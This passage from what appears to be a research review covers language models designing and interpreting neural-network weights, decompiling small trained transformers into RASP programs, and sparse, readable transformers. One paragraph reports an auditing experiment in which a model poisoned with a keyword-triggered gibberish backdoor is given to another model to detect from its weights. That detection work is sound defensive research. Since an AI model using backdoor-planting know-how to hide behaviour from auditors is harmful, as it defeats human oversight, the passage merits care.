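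Its networks for these tasks are mostly lists of rules. The best one for judging sentiment has a neuron for each of 1,515 hand-written word patterns, and an attention head that detects a preceding word such as "not" and reverses positive evidence. The network for sorting questions checks for about 400 keyword patterns and outputs a default category if none match. It was right 87% of the time.

These networks stayed at around 190,000 parameters, about a thousand times as many as the algorithmic ones. One of the control sessions produced rule lists for sorting questions that had 207 million parameters and could beat the original. Adding more rules can raise accuracy, but the network then loses the short explanation that made hand design attractive. Mehta and colleagues also note that building deep hierarchies of features without training remains an open problem.

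Results from games and control tasks fit this pattern. Kundu asked Claude Opus 5.5 to write controllers without feedback. In four of five environments, they beat networks trained for 100,000 steps. All the controllers used textbook methods. Goworek and colleagues found that older models could write a good game-playing program in Python well before they could write it as weights. Opus 5, from July 2026, wrote a Breakout program that scored 580 points but a network that scored only about 31. GPT-6 Astra largely closed that gap, but the networks it wrote for handwritten digits still performed far worse than trained ones.

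Size alone doesn't prevent hand design. Kundu's Claude also wrote a network with 1.48 million parameters that plays Go on a small board, and it won at least 85% of its games against each of three fairly weak trained opponents. Hand design seems to work for roughly those tasks where people, or the models that learned from them, can state what to compute.

### Reading an algorithm from raw weights

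Language models can often also read an algorithm out of a hand-designed network's weights. Goworek and colleagues gave two models the weights of Astra's Breakout network and the rules of the game, and let them analyse the weights in Python without running the network. Each wrote a program that chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. The models found that two neurons track the ball's direction and four predict where it will land, which matches Astra's description of the design.

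Trained networks are harder to interpret. In each of three attempts, Astra named the right game for all four trained networks it was shown, and its accuracy fell to chance when Goworek and colleagues shuffled the weights. But the first layer of such a network is almost a map of the board, and a person can see the same layout in a simple heatmap. On new games, Astra recovered the layout but missed most of the rules. In a version of Whac-A-Mole, for example, it found the nine holes but not which action hits a mole.

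In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) tried to distinguish reading a network's weights from guessing about them. Ahmed gave Claude Opus 5.5 all the weights of small image classifiers, without tools or class names. Claude's arithmetic was good. For example, in one network, the running averages of variance were close to 0.729. These averages start at 1 and keep 90% of their old value at each update, so Claude correctly inferred that training had stopped after about three updates (0.9³ = 0.729).

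Claude's interpretations were much less reliable. One classifier sorted photographs into the ten classes of the well-known CIFAR-10 dataset, and Claude correctly found that its outputs fell into two groups, vehicles and animals. When Ahmed changed the order of the outputs, Claude still found the two groups but named the classes as if they were in the usual order, and it was wrong about all nine of the pairs it interpreted. It also mistook a satellite-image classifier with 99.57% accuracy for an animal classifier, and labelled its output for trees "frog". Most of these tests were run only once, and 125,000 weights would be hard for anyone to follow by hand, but the errors suggest that Claude based its interpretations on familiar datasets.

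Kundu found similarly mixed results. Claude correctly identified attention heads that copy text in all 15 runs on small language models, this time with Python available. Asked what those models had been trained on, it answered "English" every time, though only one of the three had been trained on it. Size also affected accuracy in a test cited by *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026), where Astra, without tools, read networks of 353 weights reliably but did worse on networks of 3,457.

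Safety auditors would want to find behaviour deliberately hidden in a network. Goworek and colleagues trained a language model to produce gibberish whenever it saw a certain keyword, then gave Astra the weights of that model and those of a clean one. Without running any code, Astra identified the poisoned model in all ten attempts. When the model was poisoned only at the end of training, Astra succeeded in seven of ten attempts, which could be luck. Astra did not find the keyword or work out what it did in any of these runs.

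## Programs recovered from trained transformers

A decompiler translates a network's weights back into source code, the reverse of what Tracr does. This is a more systematic way to read weights than asking a language model about them. If it worked on trained transformers, researchers could compare the programs learned in training with the ones people design.

### Decompiling Tracr's networks

Tracr makes it easy to produce examples for training a decompiler, because every compiled network comes with its source code. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) generated about 533,000 random RASP programs of 5 to 12 lines and compiled them with Tracr. They trained a transformer, whose design they borrowed from a speech-to-text model, to read a network's weight matrices and write out the program.

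On 1,000 new programs, the decompiler reproduced 26% exactly, and 73% of its programs gave the same outputs as the originals. An exact match is a harsh test, since different programs can compile to the same weights. In one case, the decompiler confused taking a number's absolute value with replacing negative numbers by zero, which makes no difference when the number is a count. But the 73% may overstate the decompiler's success, because a program with the right outputs can have the wrong steps. In a sample of 10,000 of the random programs, about 60% gave the same outputs as at least one other program, though only about 5% had the same code as another.

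Thurnherr and Riesen did not test their decompiler on trained networks, whose weights look very different from those of networks compiled by Tracr. Their decompiler has about 1,000 times as many parameters as the networks it can decompile. They suggest working on compressed Tracr networks as a step towards trained ones.

### Short programs and long inputs

Research on length generalisation gave people a reason to look for programs in trained transformers. Zhou and colleagues conjectured that if a task has a short RASP program, a transformer trained on short inputs will also work on longer ones. Xinting Huang and others later developed this idea. The strong form of the conjecture is that transformers generalise to longer inputs on these tasks and no others.

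The evidence for the conjecture came mostly from comparing the tasks that have short programs with the tasks on which networks generalise, as in Altabaa and colleagues' tests of C-RASP, rather than from the networks' weights. An obvious explanation for the overlap would be that the trained transformer runs the short program, but comparing tasks does not show this directly.

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) decompiled small GPT-2-style transformers trained in the ordinary way. Earlier decompilers, including Thurnherr and Riesen's and two others, had worked on networks that Tracr produced.

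### From weights to sixteen million lines

The first step rewrites the network as a program without simplifying anything. The program is written in D-RASP, which has RASP's select, aggregate and elementwise operations, but its selectors hold attention scores for a softmax instead of yes-or-no entries. A program starts with two variables, `token` and `pos`, which are one-hot vectors for the token and its position.

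At the input, the residual stream is the sum E·token + P·pos, where E and P are the network's embedding matrices. An attention score is the product of two such sums, one for the query and one for the key, so multiplying it out gives four terms. One of them is

token(i)ᵀ (Eᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K E) token(j)

The matrix in brackets has one row and one column for each token in the vocabulary. It shows how strongly each token attends to each other token, and a person can read it without knowing what the network's hidden dimensions mean. The other three terms involve positions. Each term becomes one `select` line.

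Later layers work the same way, with a separate variable for every path that information can take through the heads and MLPs. With four heads per layer, each layer multiplies the number of variables by ten, and a four-layer network becomes a program of 16,201,616 lines.

This program computes exactly what the network does, provided layer normalisation can be replaced with a linear operation. The scaling factor in normalisation varies from input to input, so Huang and colleagues replace it with a learned constant. If this changes the network's answers too much, the extraction fails.

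### Pruning the program

The second step uses causal tests to remove lines. Huang and colleagues give each connection a gate that can replace its signal with a constant. They train the gates and constants to keep the outputs close to the original network's while leaving as few connections open as possible. To avoid writing out all sixteen million lines, they first prune connections between whole heads and MLPs, then individual paths, and finally the separate terms in the attention scores.

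In the last step, they try to replace every remaining matrix and MLP with a simple operation from a library, such as "the key equals the query" or "set the largest entry to 1 and the others to 0". If no operation fits a matrix, they push its entries towards zero and whole numbers and leave a person to interpret it.

Match accuracy is the share of inputs on which the program and the network give the same answers at every position that counts. An extraction succeeds if at least one program reaches 90% match accuracy, and the shortest program that does is kept.

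For finding the most frequent letter in a string, the sixteen million lines shrank to three. A network with only one layer, which started from 56 lines, gave an equivalent program. Leaving out the rules for special tokens, it is:

```
a1 = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
logits1 = project(inp=a1, op=(inp==out))
prediction = softmax(logits1)
```

Because the selector is empty, the head attends equally to every position. Averaging the one-hot vectors gives each letter's share, and `project` turns these shares directly into scores for the possible outputs. The hand-set majority detector used the same kind of averaging.

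### The copying program, line by line

Another network learned to copy a list of numbers that are all different. It has two layers with one head each, and its program has six lines. Again leaving out the rules for special tokens, they are:

```
1. s1 = select(q=pos, k=pos, op=(k==q-1))
2. a1 = aggregate(s=s1, v=token)
3. s2 = select(q=token, k=a1, op=(k==q))
4. a2 = aggregate(s=s2, v=token)
5. logits1 = project(inp=a2, op=(inp==out))
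6. prediction = softmax(logits1 + bias)
```

Suppose the list is 14, 23, 6. The network receives it between a start token (BOS) and a separator (SEP), then outputs the copy one number at a time, adding each number to its input before producing the next.

| Token | BOS | 14 | 23 | 6 | SEP | 14 | 23 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 (the token before it) | none | BOS | 14 | 23 | 6 | SEP | 14 | 23 |
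| a2 (the token retrieved) | | | | | 14 | 23 | 6 | SEP |
| Output | | | | | 14 | 23 | 6 | end |

- Line 1 selects the position just before the current one.
- Line 2 copies the token from there, so each position now stores its predecessor in `a1`.
- Line 3 looks for a position whose predecessor equals the current token. When the network has just written 14, this is the position of 23 in the original list. At the separator, a special rule selects the first number instead.
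- Line 4 retrieves the token at the selected position.
- Line 5 turns the retrieved token into a score for the same output.
- Line 6 adds a small preference for the end marker. After the last number, line 3 finds the separator, so no number gets a high score and the end marker wins.

This is an induction head, a mechanism also found in language models. Zhou and colleagues had already proposed it as the RASP program for this task, so the trained network's algorithm matches one that people worked out in advance. The program also shows why the numbers must all be different. If 14 occurred twice, line 3 would find two successors and line 4 would mix them.

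The network trained to sort writes its answer one number at a time. Its head attends to numbers slightly larger than the last one written, and the MLP picks the one with the most attention. It never works out each number's place in the sorted list, as Tracr's `sort_unique` does. Part of the difference comes from the format, since Tracr's network has to output the whole list at once.

### Which networks gave up a program

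Huang and colleagues trained networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. They counted a network as generalising if it got at least 90% of the longest inputs right. For each task, they tried many settings and kept the network that generalised best.

| Kind of task | Generalised | Of these, decompiled | Did not generalise | Of these, decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
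| Algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The three failures among the algorithmic tasks were parity, binary addition, and copying strings with repeated symbols. Each formal language is a set of strings defined by simple rules, and the network has to predict which symbols may come next.

The pattern fits the conjecture well, but some of the successes are easy cases. Three of the nine language programs don't use attention. Two of these look up the next symbols from the current one, and the third makes the same prediction at every position, since its language consists only of strings of 1s.

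The pattern is also less tidy when the same design is trained repeatedly. Huang and colleagues trained ten networks from different random starts for each of the eight algorithmic tasks:

| Task | Generalised | Decompiled | Different programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent letter | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Most frequent bit | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Three interleaved bit majorities | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Counting from one number to another | 1 | 1 | 1 |
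| Sorting | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Copying, no repeated pairs | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| Copying, no repeated numbers | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Copying in reverse | 8 | 9 | 4 |

Generalising and being decompilable are strongly linked, but at least six of these 80 networks are exceptions. Some generalised but could not be decompiled, and others could be decompiled but did not generalise. The last column is also encouraging for comparing trained networks with designed ones. On the most-frequent-letter task, the ten networks had seven different pruned circuits but only one program, because the circuits differed only in where the same steps took place.

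One network trained on copying without repeated pairs changed its algorithm during training without any clear change in accuracy. At step 3,300, it matched the last two tokens using attention alone. Later, it used an MLP to combine three tokens into one large variable and matched on that.

### A bracket program that counts

One of the nine languages consists of balanced strings with a single type of bracket and a maximum depth of four. The network's program has one head that attends equally to all tokens so far, which gives the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and BOS. The MLP then applies three rules:

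- Another opening bracket is allowed if (opening − closing) < 4 × BOS.
- A closing bracket is allowed if opening > closing.
- The string may end if opening = closing.

For instance, if the string so far has three opening brackets, one closing bracket and BOS, their shares are 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5. The difference between the two bracket shares is 2/5, which is above zero and below 4/5, or four times the BOS share, so either kind of bracket may follow but the string can't end. BOS occurs exactly once, so its share shrinks at the same rate as that of any single bracket when the string gets longer, and the depth limit stays at four. Chiang and Cholak's parity network uses the share of its start token for a similar purpose.

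The program keeps no stack and doesn't look for the last unmatched bracket. This doesn't establish how networks handle several types of bracket. A count is enough for one type, but the networks that Wen and colleagues studied also had to determine which type to close.

The programs for depths of 2 and 12 work similarly, but their heads give opening and closing brackets unequal attention, and other lines of code correct for it. A person would be unlikely to design the network this way.

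### What a failed extraction shows

Huang and colleagues attribute the method's failures on networks that don't generalise to the networks themselves, which may rely on tangled rules of thumb that no short program describes. They accept that the method could also fail to find a program that exists, but think this is uncommon.

The five formal languages on which networks generalised but decompiling failed give some reason to doubt this. One is the bracket language with a maximum depth of three, where the network was perfect at every length tested. Changing a 4 to a 3 in the program above would solve this task, so a short program exists. Either the network found another solution or the method missed the short program. In all five cases, the extraction failed because the layer normalisation could not be made linear.

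Normalisation might also explain part of the link with generalisation. If a network's scaling factor changes as inputs get longer, that change could make the network fail on long inputs, and replacing the factor with a constant would also change the network's answers. The two failures would then occur together, whether or not the network ran a short program on the inputs it handled well. However, when Huang and colleagues pruned the failed networks with normalisation left in place, most still needed a large share of their connections, so normalisation probably doesn't explain the whole link.

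Another problem is that a program has to match the network on inputs of up to 150 tokens, including the network's mistakes. Huang and colleagues took six networks that were nearly perfect up to 50 tokens but failed on the longest inputs, and required a match only up to 50. Three of the networks still could not be simplified. The other three could, so they did something fairly simple on short inputs.

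Running the method on networks whose program is known could measure how often it misses a program. InterpBench's training technique could supply such networks, with realistic weights and layer normalisation that affects the result. Without such a test, a failed extraction is only weak evidence that a network has no short program.

Even a successful program can miss one input in ten under the 90% threshold, and substituting library operations sometimes lowers the match below 90%. For one network that solves the interleaved majorities, the match fell from 92% to 80%, and for one that counts, from 94% to 86%. Most of the programs are also less readable than the copying program. The library covered 34% of the `select` operations, 30% of the `project` operations and 19% of the MLPs, and people had to interpret the rest from heatmaps.

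Only part of the program comes directly from the network. Its attention tables come from multiplying out the network's weights, but pruning also trains new constants, and often new MLPs, to reproduce the network's outputs. The results were fairly stable. For 10 of 21 networks, every pruning run that reached 90% gave the same program.

These results are good evidence that small transformers trained on one simple task often run short programs. They provide little evidence about language models, which learn many tasks at once. Huang and colleagues think a whole language model is unlikely to reduce to a simple program but might contain small ones, with induction heads as the best candidate.

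### Networks trained to be readable

Some researchers avoid having to decompile an ordinary network by restricting the network before they train it. In 2023, Friedman and colleagues introduced Transformer Programs, which are trained under constraints strict enough that the finished network converts directly into code. The programs' variables are mostly categories, as in Tracr.

*Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to ordinary numbers. The residual stream of its Discrete Transformer is a list of separate numbers, and each layer appends its results to the list instead of adding them to the existing ones. This prevents superposition, much as Tracr's private dimensions do. Each attention head copies one number from one position, and each MLP is split into small networks that usually take just two numbers as input. Each input to a head or MLP starts as a blend of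 the possible inputs, and training gradually narrows it to one.

After training, Zhang and colleagues identify each part separately. They test whether a head always attends a fixed distance back or always selects the largest or smallest recent value. For each small MLP, they record inputs and outputs and search for a formula that fits, such as 2u + v. They then substitute the formulas into one another, working backwards from the output, to get a short Python program. One recovered program computes exclusive-or on the last two bits. On tasks that both methods can handle, theirs did about as well as an earlier one that extracts programs from recurrent networks.

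Changing the constraints could also steer training towards different programs for the same task. This is useful for someone who wants a readable program, but the result partly reflects the designer's restrictions. It is therefore weaker evidence about what ordinary training finds than a program that Huang and colleagues extract.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI used a looser constraint and a more realistic task. They trained transformers to predict Python code, and after every training step they set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is non-zero. With so few connections, a model can't easily spread one computation across many neurons.

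They then looked for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. On average, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that predict code equally well. The circuit for quotation marks is small enough to describe completely. One neuron is active at any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value, which determines the closing mark.

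The circuit that Gao and colleagues found for nested lists resembles the bracket program, but has nothing like the share of BOS to correct for length. One head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far, and a second head compares the average with a threshold to decide between "]" and "]]". Two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 among 10 tokens, but only 0.02 among 100. Gao and colleagues predicted from the circuit that the model would close long nested lists with too few brackets, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake, which suggests that they count in a similar way.

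Sparse models are easier to read, but they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them to reach the level of the best language models. As an alternative, they trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with linear maps translating between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to output the other mark. Gao and colleagues describe these results as preliminary.

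In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) sampled single non-zero weights, because small circuits for chosen tasks don't show that the rest of a sparse model is readable. They set a weight to zero, found where the model's predictions changed most, and asked a language model to write a short Python function that picks out those places. For one weight, the function checks whether the current token is "import" or "from".

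Each function was tested on new text by removing the weight everywhere except where the function is true. If removing the weight completely raises the loss by 10 units, and restoring it only at those positions lowers it by 8, the function accounts for 80% of the effect. A function had to account for at least 75% of the effect, and restoring the weight only at all the other positions had to recover no more than 25%. The function also had to be true at no more than half of all positions.

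| Model | Non-zero weights with a reliable description |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense model trained on the same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense language model | 0.4% |

Sparse training makes single weights easier to describe, but even in the best case 85% of the non-zero weights had no reliable description. Some of these weights may have roles that a short function of nearby tokens can't express. The descriptions also fall far short of a program, because they cover only when a weight matters and not what it computes. Drori, who trained the two story models, has warned that circuits in such networks may be interpretable and still unfaithful to what the model does.
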